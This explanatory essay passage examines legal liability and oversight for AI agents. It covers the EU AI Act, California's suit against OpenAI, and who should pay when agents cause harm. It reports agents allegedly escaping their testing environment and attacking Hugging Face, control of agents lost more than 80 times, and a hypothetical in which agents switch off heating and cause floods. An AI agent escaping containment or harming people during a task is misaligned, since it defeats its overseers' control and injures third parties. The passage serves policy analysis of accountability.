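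According to the paper, a deeper problem is that the Act treats an AI system as a product whose risks stay fairly stable after release. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An overseer who had learnt the system's limits at Anthropic would have been poorly prepared to supervise it at the Journal.

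In 2026 the EU postponed companies' duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI on 16 November over how it supervised a large number of agents. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their testing environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

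The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says that the 80 cases are not confirmed cyberattacks.

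OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case is not an ordinary negligence suit by a victim. But the state's reasoning resembles the drunk-driving reply to the argument about span of control. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court accepts this, it won't matter that nobody could have read the agents' 70,000 messages as they arrived. The state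 has sued two OpenAI organisations and unnamed defendants it may identify later, rather than the employees on duty.

California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as a violation by both organisations, they would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but they would owe $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to change how the company operates.

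### Paying without knowing

Liability can get the bookseller her £40,000 and give the company a reason to prevent the next flood. Neither requires anyone to have watched the agent, so the limit on human attention doesn't prevent compensation.

But a company can pay for the damage its agents cause without learning what they are doing. Suppose the floods cost £200,000 a year, and finding out why the agents turn off the heating would cost £300,000 a year because their software keeps changing. A company that cared only about money would pay for the floods every winter and never investigate. The victims would be compensated, but nobody at the company could explain the floods or say whether next year's would be worse. Liability by itself therefore doesn't refute premise 4 of the five-step argument, which is about missing knowledge and influence.

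It can still lead companies to acquire that knowledge. If the investigations cost £20,000 a year instead and prevented most of the floods, the same company would pay for them, along with better logs and tests. Companies that had to pay for their agents' mistakes would also be more willing to adopt legal interlocks like those Blycha and colleagues propose. Court orders like those California seeks could go further, because a judge could require a company to monitor its agents even when monitoring cost more than it saved. Such orders matter most for harm that money can't repair, such as a cancer that spreads because an agent cancelled a scan.

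### The employee or the company

Suppose the law made the employee pay for the floods. She earns £50,000 a year and couldn't cover £200,000 of damage each winter. She also can't reduce the number of agents, because her managers set it. She would be a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The company would save £450,000 a year by not hiring nine colleagues for her and would pay nothing for the damage, so it would have a strong incentive to give her more agents.

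Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. By both criteria, the company should pay before the employee does. The agent's developer may also be a good candidate for liability, since it has the results of safety tests and can change the agent's design.

Making the company pay also removes much of its financial reason to blame the overseer. Under vicarious liability, proof that she ignored a warning makes the company liable rather than excusing it. Under strict liability, her conduct doesn't affect what the company owes the bookseller. Scapegoating is most useful to a company when the named overseer personally faces fines or prosecution. A law that requires a named person for every system, but doesn't limit how many systems one person can be named for, makes scapegoating easier.

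The company can still dismiss her and tell the newspapers that human error caused the flood. Sometimes she would deserve it, for example if she had turned off the frost alarms to get a quiet shift. The number of agents would then be a poor excuse.

Holding the company liable has its own weakness, because its shareholders bear the cost while the manager who put one person in charge of 5,000 agents may lose nothing. Directors' duties partly address this. Blycha and colleagues argue that directors must take reasonable steps to find out about the risks from agents, including agents that staff use without approval. Directors usually owe these duties to the company, so the bookseller couldn't rely on them. But if the directors heard about five floods one winter and changed nothing before the next, the shareholders might be able to sue them on the company's behalf.
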